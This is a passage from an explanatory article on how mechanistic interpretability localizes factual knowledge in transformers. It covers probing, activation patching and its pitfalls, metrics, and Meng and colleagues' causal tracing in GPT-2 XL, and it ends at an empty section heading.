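# How mechanistic interpretability looks for the parts of a transformer that hold specific knowledge

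## What does it mean for part of a transformer to hold a piece of knowledge?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, done by examining their internal parts. Most current work concerns transformers, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, Claude and other language models. A transformer learns its numerical weights by training on text. Its developers choose the training procedure, but not what each weight ends up doing. A trained model will complete "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle", although nobody entered that fact by hand. Localization is the attempt to find which parts of the model are responsible for such an answer.

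Mechanistic interpretability grew partly out of earlier work on probing classifiers, or probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train on a network's internal activations to predict some property of the input. This work flourished between 2016 and 2019, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field's methods up to mid-2026. Researchers tested whether a probe could recover syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length from a layer's activations, and built up a large catalogue of what networks contain.

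In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) aimed to read algorithms off the weights of the image classifier InceptionV1. They made three claims, which they called speculative: that features (directions in the space of a layer's activations) are the fundamental units of a network, that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different models. Their main example was a family of neurons that detect curves. Their evidence included the neurons' responses to curves and a check that later features built from curves, such as circle detectors, use these neurons in the expected way. This line of work became known as the Circuits programme.

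Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, applied the approach to language models. They began with toy transformers of at most two layers and left out the MLP layers, one of the two main building blocks of a real transformer. They had made little progress in understanding MLP layers and called the omission a major weakness of their work. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, investigated where a language model stores facts, and their results pointed to the MLP layers.

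### From a prompt to a prediction

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each word counts as one token, "The Space Needle is in the city of" has eight. The model looks up a vector for each token in a table called the embedding matrix. The residual stream at each position starts as that token's vector, and every later layer adds its output to it. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

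Each layer makes two additions to it. The first comes from attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between positions. For every position, a head computes a set of weights over that position and the ones before it, applies a linear transformation to the vectors it finds there, and adds the weighted mixture to the stream. A head can therefore bring something from "Needle" to "of". In GPT-like models it cannot bring anything back from "of" to "Needle", because attention runs only to earlier tokens. The second addition comes from the MLP layer, also called the feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately. If h(l) is the state of the stream at one position after layer l, then

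h(l) = h(l−1) + attention(l) + MLP(l)

Applying this equation repeatedly from the embedding h(0) shows that the stream at any layer is the embedding plus everything the heads and MLP layers have added so far. (The equation omits a normalization step, which rescales the vector before each addition.) The stream does no processing of its own, so Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel.

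An MLP layer consists of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes each neuron as a pair of weight vectors, a key k and a value v. The neuron's activation is s = σ(k · x), where x is the stream after attention and σ is a nonlinear function. The layer's output is the sum s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + … over all its neurons. A neuron whose key matches the state at "Needle" thus adds its fixed value vector to the stream there. Many recent models also multiply the activation by a gate, which complicates the formula, but the general description still holds.

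After the final layer, the model multiplies the state at the last position, "of", by another matrix to get one score for each token in its vocabulary. It then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives probabilities. A model that has learned the fact gives "Seattle" a high probability.

This architecture limits where the answer can come from. When the model processes "Needle", it has no access to "is in the city of", so what its layers add at that position can't depend on the question being about a city. The embedding of "of" contains no information about any landmark, so the last position can only come to contain information about this landmark if attention brings something over from the earlier words.

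A "component" here is any part of the model that researchers can intervene on, such as a whole layer, an attention head, a single neuron or a direction in activation space. The contributions summed in the equation are not independent, because every layer computes its output from what earlier layers have added. Removing one term therefore changes many of the terms after it.

### Facts and competences

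Interpretability researchers often write a fact as a tuple of subject, relation and object, for example (Space Needle, is in the city of, Seattle). Meng and colleagues prompt a model with the subject and relation, then examine its prediction of the object. One prompt is weak evidence that the model holds the fact, because "Space Needle" and "Seattle" occur together so often that the model might predict "Seattle" after almost any sentence about the tower. A better test adds paraphrases, for which the answer should stay the same, and prompts with other subjects or relations, for which it should change.

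Competence in a domain, such as writing grammatical English or working out what a character in a story believes, can't be reduced to a list of tuples, and no single next token shows that a model has it. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers who look for circuits define a capability as a dataset of queries that exercise it, and they count a set of components as successful if it recovers the model's performance on that dataset. One much-studied case is indirect object identification, in which the model has to finish a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name, "Mary". This definition covers only the behavior that the dataset tests. The components that researchers find may also contain no facts, since the model can choose between Mary and John without knowing anything about either.

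Philosophers have asked whether "knowledge" is the right word for what a network has, and *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) examines this question for knowledge of rules. A system with a database has explicit knowledge because it retrieves the relevant entry, which helps cause the output. A neural network has no such entries. Its weights determine how it processes an input, and single weights generally do not correspond to single rules. The network can still conform to a rule, which is knowledge in a weak sense, but this does not explain why it conforms. This gap motivates an intermediate notion, tacit knowledge, which would require a suitable causal structure inside the system but not an explicit statement of the rule. If researchers found one component that supplied "Seattle" whenever a prompt called for the location of the Space Needle, and did nothing for other landmarks, the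 network would look more like a database than the philosophical picture suggests.

### Three meanings of "encodes"

The claim that a layer encodes the location of the Space Needle could mean any of three things, each of which needs separate evidence: that an observer can decode the location from the layer's activations, that the model uses those activations to produce its answer, or that the layer's weights store the fact.

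Probing tests whether information can be decoded from a model's activations. A linear probe computes ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is an activation and researchers fit W and b to labelled examples. To probe for the city a landmark is in, they would collect activations at the last token of many landmarks' names, train the probe on some landmarks and test it on the rest. Success on the held-out landmarks would show that a linear function can extract the city from the activation, or at least something that correlates with the city.

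A sufficiently flexible probe can produce misleading results because it may compute the answer itself or fit noise. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend using simple probes, along with the control tasks that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. In a control task, researchers assign random labels to the inputs and train the same kind of probe on them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If selectivity is low, the probe may be accurate on the real task because of its own capacity.

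Another argument for linear probes is based on what the network itself can use. *Use and usability* (2026), a study of the concept of representation across several disciplines, treats linear decoding as an approximation of what the next layer or brain area can extract. The approximation is imperfect because single biological neurons can perform nonlinear operations, and because sparse wiring may keep them from combining signals that a linear probe can combine. On this view, whether information is in a usable format depends on what is decoding it, much as an encrypted file is readable only to someone with the key.

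Finding information with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examines trials in which a model chose the wrong answer from about fifty candidates. In one condition, a linear probe trained on the final layer's residual stream recovered the correct answer with an accuracy of 0.739, about 37 times chance. This doesn't quite prove that the model made no use of the information, which may have raised the correct answer's probability without making it the model's choice.

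Intervening on a model's activations can settle more than probing them. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) studied a probe that separates true from false statements in the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google model. The researchers broke the probe's direction down into features with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that decomposes activations into many more specific directions. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's behaviour was to each. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Ablating features that ranked high on both flipped the model's output up to 27% of the time. Ablating the same number of features that ranked high only on alignment with the probe flipped it 6% of the time, compared with 1% for random features. Removing these probe-only features mostly changed the probe's own reading.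 This probe therefore drew largely on information that had little influence on the model's behaviour.

That result comes from one probe on one model, but similar gaps appear elsewhere. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) studies how four models represent the relation between a concept and its parent category. The parent was linearly decodable in all four. In Qwen3 14B, however, the directions that carried it had only weak control over the model's word predictions, while two Llama models did fairly well on both decodability and control. Neuroscientists have seen the same problem in human vision. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites work in which researchers could decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those representations predicted how people categorized the object.

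Researchers can also use probes in causal tests. Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, subtracts from the activation h its component along the probe's direction w, leaving h − (h·w / ‖w‖²)w. Researchers then check whether the model's behaviour changes. If performance gets worse, the information probably mattered, provided the erasure did not damage anything else. If nothing changes, the model may still have been using the information, because a second copy could have replaced what was erased.

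Storage is a claim about a model's weights, which persist between runs, whereas decodability and use are claims about its activations, which exist only while it is running. When a model processes a recipe, its activations may contain no trace of the Space Needle, but its weights still hold whatever lets it answer "Seattle" when somebody asks where the Space Needle is.

Part of a transformer can supply information that its weights don't store. A clear example is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated sequences. Given the tokens A B C A B, it attends from the second B to the earlier C and raises the probability that C comes next. It depends on a head in an earlier layer that writes information about the first B into C's position. Elhage and colleagues found this pair of heads in a two-layer attention-only model, and ablation experiments confirm that induction heads support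 learning from context in such models. But the heads work for arbitrary tokens, so their weights cannot contain the fact that C follows B. The weights contain only a procedure for copying that information from the prompt.

Similarly, Meng and colleagues found that the state at the last token of the Space Needle prompt, in the last layers, has a strong causal effect on the answer. They called this unsurprising, since the model computes its output from that state. The effect does not show that the last layers store the model's knowledge of geography. To investigate where knowledge is stored, they ran separate experiments in which they altered the weights.

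*AI Engram* (2026) takes its standard for finding a stored fact from research on animal memory, where an engram is the physical trace that a memory leaves in the brain. The standard has four criteria (specificity, reactivation, sufficiency and necessity), which the paper translates into algebraic constraints on a network's weights. In a transformer, a concept's engram would be the part of the weights that holds the concept. Removing that part would delete the concept, and inserting it into a model would add the concept, in both cases leaving unrelated knowledge intact. This test is hard to meet because one weight matrix typically supports many concepts.

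### Necessity and sufficiency

Necessity and sufficiency also make claims about use precise. Barez and colleagues define a component as necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears when researchers remove the component, and as sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active.

The usual test of necessity is ablation, which means setting the component's activation to zero, to an average, or to its value on some other input. If ablating an MLP layer at "Needle" makes the probability of "Seattle" fall sharply, the layer was necessary for that answer. To test sufficiency, researchers use a form of activation patching. They give the model a prompt about a different landmark, such as the Eiffel Tower, copy in the component's activation from the Space Needle run, and see whether the model now answers "Seattle".

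The test of sufficiency is weaker than the definition, which describes a component acting alone. In the experiment, the rest of the network still runs, and all the later layers respond to the new activation. A positive result therefore shows that the activation is enough to produce the answer in an otherwise working model. For circuits, which are small sets of connected components, researchers apply a stricter test by holding every connection outside the circuit at its value from the corrupted run.

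Tests of necessity can mislead in both directions. If a model has several pathways to the same answer, ablating one may change nothing, even if the model normally relies on it. Conversely, erasing the residual stream at the last position destroys every answer the model could give, so the stream is necessary for the Space Needle fact, but no more than for any other answer. Barez and colleagues therefore also ask for specificity, which researchers can check by testing the same intervention on control behaviours. Real circuits seldom meet all the criteria at once. By the survey's estimate, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour it is supposed to account for.

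### Localization as a starting point

In their survey, Barez and colleagues define knowledge localization as finding the places in a model, from whole layers down to subspaces, where activations causally affect some capability or behaviour. This definition is about what the model uses, and it is broad enough to cover a tendency to refuse requests as well as knowledge of landmarks. But they also describe localization as finding where knowledge is most decodable and, when discussing knowledge editing, as finding the MLP blocks that store it. These senses are easy to confuse, so it is worth checking whether the evidence for any localization result comes from a probe, an intervention on activations or a change to the weights.

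Barez and colleagues conclude that localization is "a useful starting point for mechanistic understanding, but not a self-contained analysis". Knowing where an effect occurs does not explain how the model computes or represents the information. Suppose that patching identifies one MLP layer at "Needle". That layer might retrieve the city from the name in one step, finish a retrieval that earlier layers had begun, or supply some other attribute of the tower from which later layers derive the city. The patching result is consistent with all three. To distinguish between such possibilities, they look to finer-grained methods such as circuit discovery.

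Their other reason is redundancy. Transformers usually have more capacity than they need and can process the same information in several places, depending on the input, so a component with a strong effect may still be a small part of the mechanism. Localization assumes that certain information is concentrated in particular places, and the methods do not automatically test this assumption. Any procedure that ranks components will put one first, even when the knowledge is spread thinly over many layers, so the size of an effect matters as much as its location.

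## How does activation patching show that a component matters?

Activation patching measures how much of the difference between a model's outputs on two prompts depends on one component. Other names for the technique include interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis, though some of these also refer to particular variants (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*).

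### Three runs and a score

Suppose researchers want to know where a model handles the identity of a landmark. They pair "The Space Needle is in the city of", which the model completes with "Seattle", with "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", which it completes with "Paris". The prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that every position in one has a counterpart in the other. The experiment then takes three runs, which Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out as follows:

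1. In the clean run, the model processes the Space Needle prompt and the researchers save its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the Eiffel Tower prompt and the researchers record its output.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the Eiffel Tower prompt again, but the researchers overwrite one activation, such as the output of one MLP layer at "Tower", with the activation they saved at "Needle". All later layers then compute their outputs from the altered residual stream.

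Researchers need a metric to compare the runs, and many use one based on logits, the scores that the model gives to tokens before it converts them into probabilities. The logit difference here is the logit of "Seattle" minus the logit of "Paris". If it is 3, "Seattle" is about 20 times as probable as "Paris", because e³ ≈ 20. If it is −1, "Paris" is about 2.7 times as probable as "Seattle".

Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. The corruption cost 4 points and the patch brought back 3 of them:

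recovered share = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 3/4 = 75%

A score of 0% means the patch changed nothing, and a score of 100% means it restored the clean result. A component that works against the right answer gets a negative score.

The 75% is the share of the difference that the patch recovers, not a share of the model's knowledge, and the scores of different components need not add up to 100%. For example, restoring the embeddings of both subject tokens recovers the whole difference, because it turns the corrupted prompt back into the clean one. Restoring the residual stream at the last position after the final layer also recovers all of it. Researchers therefore patch many layers and positions and look at where the effect appears and disappears.

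The choice of prompts determines what activation patching can find. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Pairing it with its Italian translation locates the components that handle the language of the text, while pairing it with "The Louvre is in" locates those that handle the landmark. Comparing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" locates the components that determine which attribute of the building the model recalls. Whatever the two prompts share stays constant, so patching a component that responds only to the shared part has no effect.

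### Roots in causal inference

The reasoning behind patching comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates the routes by which a cause produces its effect. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that first appeared in 2001, discusses a drug that gives some patients headaches. These patients take aspirin, which also affects their disease. To isolate the effect that passes through aspirin, one would withhold the drug but give each patient as much aspirin as he or she would have taken while on it. In symbols, the natural indirect effect is

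NIE = E[Y(x\*, Z(x))] − E[Y(x\*)]

where x is treatment, x\* is no treatment, Z(x) is the aspirin a patient would take under treatment, Y is the outcome and E is the average over patients. In activation patching, the corrupted prompt corresponds to no treatment, the clean prompt to treatment and the patched component to aspirin. The 3 points that the patch recovered in the example are thus the component's indirect effect, out of a total effect of 4.

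This quantity is hard to measure in patients, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the drug. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out that a language model can be observed under both conditions. They treated neurons and attention heads as mediators of gender bias in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. After "The nurse said that", one version of the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the ratio rose to about 13.1. To find a neuron's indirect effect, they left "nurse" in the prompt, set the neuron to the value it had taken with "man", and measured the ratio again. In a related experiment on attention in GPT-2 small, intervening on 10 of the 144 heads matched the effect of intervening on all of them.

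*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) used the same intervention to test a hypothesis about the algorithm a network runs. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it adds the first two at some internal location and then adds the third. The researcher gives it (1, 2, 3) but replaces the activation at that location with its value from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the network should output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, rather than 6 or 15. This test is more demanding than checking whether the output changes, because the hypothesis has to predict the new output for every pair of inputs. Geiger and colleagues ran it on two models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The more accurate model, based on the transformer BERT, partly matched a logical algorithm for the task, but the weaker one, an older kind of network,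 did not.

### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

In the Space Needle example, the researchers put a clean activation into a corrupted run. They could also do the reverse, putting an activation from the Eiffel Tower run into the Space Needle run to see whether the preference for "Seattle" weakens. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first direction denoising, which tests whether the activation is sufficient for the behavior, and the second noising, which tests whether it is necessary. They use these names even when the experiment involves no random noise.

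Heimersheim and Nanda show that these tests can give opposite results, using a three-component circuit in which A and B feed into C, and C determines the output. In their example, A and B are each 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and the model answers correctly when C is 1.

| Circuit | Denoising: A restored in the corrupted run | Noising: A corrupted in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
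| C = A AND B | C = 0, so the behaviour does not return | C = 0, so the behaviour breaks |
| C = A OR B | C = 1, so the behaviour returns | C = 1, so the behaviour survives |

In the AND circuit, restoring only A or only B leaves the output incorrect because the other component is still corrupted. Denoising one component at a time therefore misses both, while noising finds both. In the OR circuit, either component can keep the output correct without the other, so noising one at a time misses both and denoising finds both.

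A null result therefore does not prove that a component is irrelevant. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability techniques for non-experts, treats an unchanged output after denoising as a sign that the model encoded the relevant information elsewhere. That inference would be wrong in the AND circuit, because A carries information the model needs.

Noising and denoising a component can give different results because transformers, like AND and OR gates, are nonlinear. In a linear system, reversing a change exactly reverses its effect, so denoising a component would recover as much as noising it destroys. Pearl proved a more general relation, in which the total effect of a change equals its indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. This reduces to "total = direct + indirect" when the system is linear.

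Real models contain structures similar to both gates. An attention head that depends on an earlier head behaves somewhat like an AND gate. Backup heads resemble OR gates because they contribute little until researchers disable another head, at which point they take over part of its work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which such compensation replaced about 70% of the lost contribution. At that rate, disabling a head that normally adds 2 points to the logit difference would lower the difference by only about 0.6, so the head would look less important than it is.

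Denoising also tends to favour late components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". If researchers replace both words with random ones, restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", because its saved activation already includes the result of the head's copying. Restoring the head alone does not, since the neuron still lacks "Peace". Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both word embeddings as necessary. A successful denoising experiment thus finds a cross-section of the circuit through which the needed information passes, but may miss everything before it.

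### What to put in place of an activation

Zero ablation is the simplest way to remove a component's contribution, but zero usually has no special meaning in the model. Suppose one coordinate of a head's output always lies between 4 and 6. The later layers were trained with a value of about 5 there. Setting it to 0 moves it much further than any change of landmark would, so the model may fail for reasons unrelated to the Space Needle. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) conclude in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that one cannot tell from a drop in performance after zero ablation whether the component was important or the model was merely outside its normal range.

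Mean ablation replaces a component's value with its average over a dataset, which would keep this coordinate near 5 and is less disruptive. But the average can still be abnormal. If a component's value is always close to either −1 or 1, its mean can be near 0, a value it never takes. Other researchers have proposed optimal ablation, which uses the replacement value that distorts the model's output least.

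Meng and colleagues corrupted the prompt instead, by adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. They then restored clean activations one place at a time, which makes their causal tracing a form of denoising. This method needs no second prompt, but such noisy embeddings never occurred in the model's training, and the result depends heavily on the amount of noise. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still produce the right answer.

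The last option is to take the replacement from a run on another real prompt, as in the Space Needle example. The model then processes ordinary text in both runs, and researchers can choose which property to change. Hanna and colleagues describe this as a way to avoid activations outside the normal range.

Some uses of activation patching can create activations that never occur naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a short geometric proof. If a model's natural activations have two coordinates and fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin, then (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. A similar argument applies to almost any shape, so patching individual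 neurons will eventually create combinations that never occur naturally. Grant and colleagues also found that three common intervention methods produced activations that diverged from natural ones in practice.

When patching replaces a component's whole output, the copied vector did occur naturally, so the proof does not apply to it directly. But the patched run combines that vector with activations from a different prompt, and later layers may never have processed that combination. Grant and colleagues call a divergence from normal activations harmless if later layers ignore the abnormal part, and pernicious if it activates pathways that ordinary inputs leave inactive. In the pernicious case, the patched model may give the predicted answer through a mechanism it does not normally use.

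*reward-lens* (2026) describes a library that flags suspicious patches by recording the normal distribution of each component's activations and marking patched activations that lie too far from it. It classes a marked activation as pernicious if the patch produced at least 10% of the original difference in output. This label is only a reason to check further, because an unusual activation with a large effect may still act through the normal mechanism.

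### How much the corruption method matters

Zhang and Nanda tested whether these choices change what researchers find. For factual recall, they collected 145 pairs of prompts; the prompts in each pair had the same number of tokens but different answers. They ran the prompts through GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and corrupted the subject in two ways. The first added Gaussian noise to the subject's embeddings, with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. The second, token replacement, swapped in another subject, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. They then restored the outputs of five adjacent MLP layers at a time, at the subject's last token.

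The effects peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak barely stood out with token replacement. Zhang and Nanda patched different numbers of adjacent layers, and the peak was two to five times higher with noise in every case. This held whether they measured probability or logit difference.

When Zhang and Nanda tested another model, GPT-J, on addition and subtraction, token replacement gave sharper peaks than noise, by a factor of up to four. For multiplication, the two methods nearly agreed. Noise therefore does not always exaggerate localization, so a researcher cannot correct for the choice of method by scaling down the effects measured with noise.

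Zhang and Nanda also tried to recover the known circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. In this task, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had earlier found Name Mover heads, which copy the right name to the output, and S-Inhibition heads, which make the Name Movers attend less to the repeated name. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", either with noise or by changing it to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. They then patched the heads one at a time, averaged the effects over 500 prompts, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean.

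When the metric was probability, token replacement detected one of the three Name Movers and three of the four S-Inhibition heads, while noise detected no Name Movers and two S-Inhibition heads. When the metric was logit difference, both methods detected one Name Mover and three S-Inhibition heads, but they still disagreed about other parts of the circuit.

Two of the three Name Movers went undetected under every combination of method and metric until Zhang and Nanda corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" and left the second "John" alone. Five of the six combinations then detected all three Name Movers, but none detected any S-Inhibition heads. Patching traces whatever information the corruption changes. Corrupting the first two names changes the names that Name Movers copy, while corrupting the second "John" changes which of the two names is correct.

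Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise and token replacement disagree because noise disrupts the model's mechanisms as well as removing information. They looked for evidence in the Name Movers, which gave an average of 58% of their attention to the right name on clean prompts. Token replacement preserved this pattern, with the roles of the names exchanged. Under noise, the heads divided their attention between the names, at 26% and 21%. Restoring the S-Inhibition heads after token replacement brought back the full logit difference (a normalized score of 1.04), but after noise it brought back only about half (0.49). Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and it concerns one circuit in a small model, but it is still a good reason to prefer token replacement when a suitable prompt exists, as they recommend.

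Restoring several layers together can also have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. When Zhang and Nanda restored windows of 3, 5 and 10 MLP layers, the peak effects were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times that sum. The layers may do something together that none does alone, or the window may block corrupted information that would otherwise get through between restored layers. In either case the effect belongs to the whole window, so a peak at "layer 16" does not mean that layer 16 produced it. Zhang and Nanda advise patching single layers first and using windows only if the individual effects are small.

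### Which metric to use

The recovered share also depends on the metric. If "Seattle" and "Paris" are the only possible answers, the earlier logit differences of 3, −1 and 2 give "Seattle" a probability of 95% in the clean run, 27% in the corrupted run and 88% in the patched run. The patch therefore recovers about 90% of the difference when measured by probability, compared with 75% when measured by logits.

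Another metric is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the model's whole output distribution with the clean one:

KL = Σ P_clean(t) · log(P_clean(t) / P(t))

The sum runs over all tokens t, and P is the distribution in the corrupted or patched run. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical. In the two-answer example, the patch removes about 97% of the divergence. The component has the same effect in all three cases, and only the scale differs.

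Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference because components add vectors to the residual stream, and apart from normalization, each addition changes the logits by a corresponding amount. Probability depends on the logits exponentially, so a component that adds 2 to the right answer's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on what the other components have added. When the probability is already near 100%, raising the logit further barely changes it.

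Measuring probability can also make it harder to detect components that work against the right answer. The circuit for indirect object identification contains two Negative Name Movers, which lower the logit of the right name. After token replacement, the right name had an average probability of only 3%, so no patch could reduce it by more than 3 percentage points. Patching one of the two heads reduced it by 2.2 points, which was below Zhang and Nanda's detection threshold. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability fell to 0.05% and they could detect neither head with this metric, but they could still detect both using the logit difference.

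The metric can change which words appear to matter. In the experiment on factual recall, Zhang and Nanda compared the effects at the subject's last token with those at its middle tokens. With token replacement, the last token's effects were 4.33 times as large when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times as large by logit difference. With added noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger effects by logit difference.

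The logit difference can also mislead, because it rises when the right answer's logit rises or when the wrong answer's logit falls. In a corrupted run, the wrong answer has the higher logit, so a patch that only damages the model may look helpful. If a patch made the logits for "Seattle" and "Paris" equal, the logit difference would rise from −1 to 0 and the formula would give a recovery of 25%. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend also checking the logits or log probabilities of the individual answers.

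KL divergence doesn't require choosing two answers to compare, and it detects harmful components as well as helpful ones, but it also includes changes in the probabilities of tokens unrelated to the question. Accuracy counts only whether the right answer comes first, which makes it too coarse for exploration. When many components each contribute a little, only the one that changes the top answer gets credit. Accuracy is more useful for checking a complete circuit, where the question is whether the model still gets the answer right.

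### What a patching result licenses

A positive result supports a claim about the difference between two sets of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them can find components that distinguish the two politicians, but not components that establish that the answer should be a country, because these do the same thing in both runs. The result also does not extend to kinds of prompts that the researchers did not test.

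The direction of the patch further limits what researchers can claim. Noising supports the claim that a component is part of the circuit, and denoising supports the claim that the restored components form a cross-section of it. Neither shows that these components are the smallest set that would work. For that reason, Heimersheim and Nanda separate exploratory patching, which changes one component at a time to generate hypotheses, from confirmatory patching, which noises everything outside a proposed circuit. They suggest using prompts with narrow differences for exploration and a wide range of prompts for confirmation.

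*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends a similar combination of evidence. Patching should restore the behaviour, ablation should destroy it, a simpler replacement circuit should preserve it, and the effect should carry over to examples that weren't used in the search. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2026) applies some of this advice to 45 sets of short Python programs in which a comment or name either agrees with the code or contradicts it. All versions of a program have the same number of tokens, and the researchers patched in both directions. In four models, the effects began at the changed words in early layers, moved to a few intermediate tokens, and reached the end of the prompt in late layers.

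A more fundamental problem arises when researchers combine results from separate patches. Suppose patching head B changes the logit difference by 0.5, and researchers want to know whether it would still do so if an earlier head, A, had a different output. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows that they generally cannot find this out by patching one component at a time. When they patch A, B receives a different input and computes a new output, so they never observe A's changed output together with B's original output, or with an output they choose for B.

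Kadu and colleagues calculate how much patching heads separately leaves undetermined in a simplified case, where each head's output is a single number, earlier outputs affect later ones linearly, and the logit difference is a cubic polynomial in these numbers. With two heads, the polynomial has 10 coefficients. Patching the heads separately moves the model along two straight lines that meet at the clean state, and measurements along these lines can fix only 7 of the 10 dimensions of the coefficient space, leaving 30% undetermined. With five heads, there are 56 coefficients and at most 16 dimensions can be fixed, leaving 71.4% undetermined. In 185 runs on three real models, they found no case where separate patching missed an interaction completely. But in 171 of those runs, the interaction they predicted between two components showed up more than ten times as strongly, in mean square, when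 they patched both together.

They propose to run the missing combinations. Let Y(A, B) be the logit difference with both original outputs, and let A′ and B′ be replacements. Their test computes

T = Y(A′, B′) − Y(A′, B) − Y(A, B′) + Y(A, B)

If B's effect is the same whatever A does, T is zero. In both an AND gate and an OR gate, B's effect depends on A, so T is not zero. With 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one, the AND gate gives T = 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 1, and the OR gate gives T = 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1.

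Kadu and colleagues applied this test to the S-Inhibition heads and Name Movers in GPT-2 small. In the median run, the root mean square of T across the tested states was 2.62% of the Name Mover's typical effect, though single states deviated by up to 17.4%. A preregistered replication with 24 new prompts also found small interactions. The planned comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive because most of those heads' interactions were too close to numerical error, so Kadu and colleagues still describe the result as exploratory.

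For this pair of heads, adding separately measured effects gives a good approximation of their combined effect, as long as researchers hold the Name Mover's output fixed when they change the S-Inhibition head. But an ordinary patch on the S-Inhibition head changes where the Name Mover attends and therefore what it writes. Wang and colleagues thought the S-Inhibition heads had most of their effect this way.

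## What did causal tracing find about where facts are recalled?

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to look for single facts in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters. They added noise to the subject of each prompt and then restored clean activations one place at a time.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tested GPT-2 XL on prompts from CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records introduced in the same paper. It used a random sample of 1,000 prompts for which the model named the correct object before any other capitalized word. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and about 8.5% in the corrupted run, which used ten noise samples per prompt. The paper then repeated the third run for every combination of token and layer, restoring the residual stream at one combination each time.

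They measured total and indirect effects as changes in the probability of the right answer, o:

total effect = P_clean(o) − P_corrupted(o)

indirect effect of a state = P_restored(o) − P_corrupted(o)

Averaged over the 1,000 facts, the total effect was 18.6 percentage points.

### An early site and a late site

Strong effects appeared in two regions. One was a "late site" in the upper layers at the last token of the prompt, which was unsurprising because the model produces its prediction from there. The other was an "early site" in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, which Meng and colleagues presented as a new discovery. Restoring only the layer 15 state at that token recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the total effect.

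The subject's last token is a plausible place for recall because attention runs only to earlier tokens, which makes this the first position where the model has the whole name. But it was also the last token with noise added, so restoring it might have had an effect only because it stopped the noise from spreading. To check this, Meng and colleagues also added noise to the token after the subject. The effects became somewhat smaller but stayed concentrated at the subject's last token.

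A state in the residual stream combines the outputs of earlier layers, so Meng and colleagues also restored the outputs of MLP and attention layers separately. Restoring a single layer's output had a negligible effect, so they restored windows of ten adjacent layers. At the subject's last token, the best MLP window recovered 6.6 points and the best attention window only 1.6. At the prompt's last token, attention mattered more, and its best window, centred on layer 32, recovered about 8 points.

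### The severed-graph test

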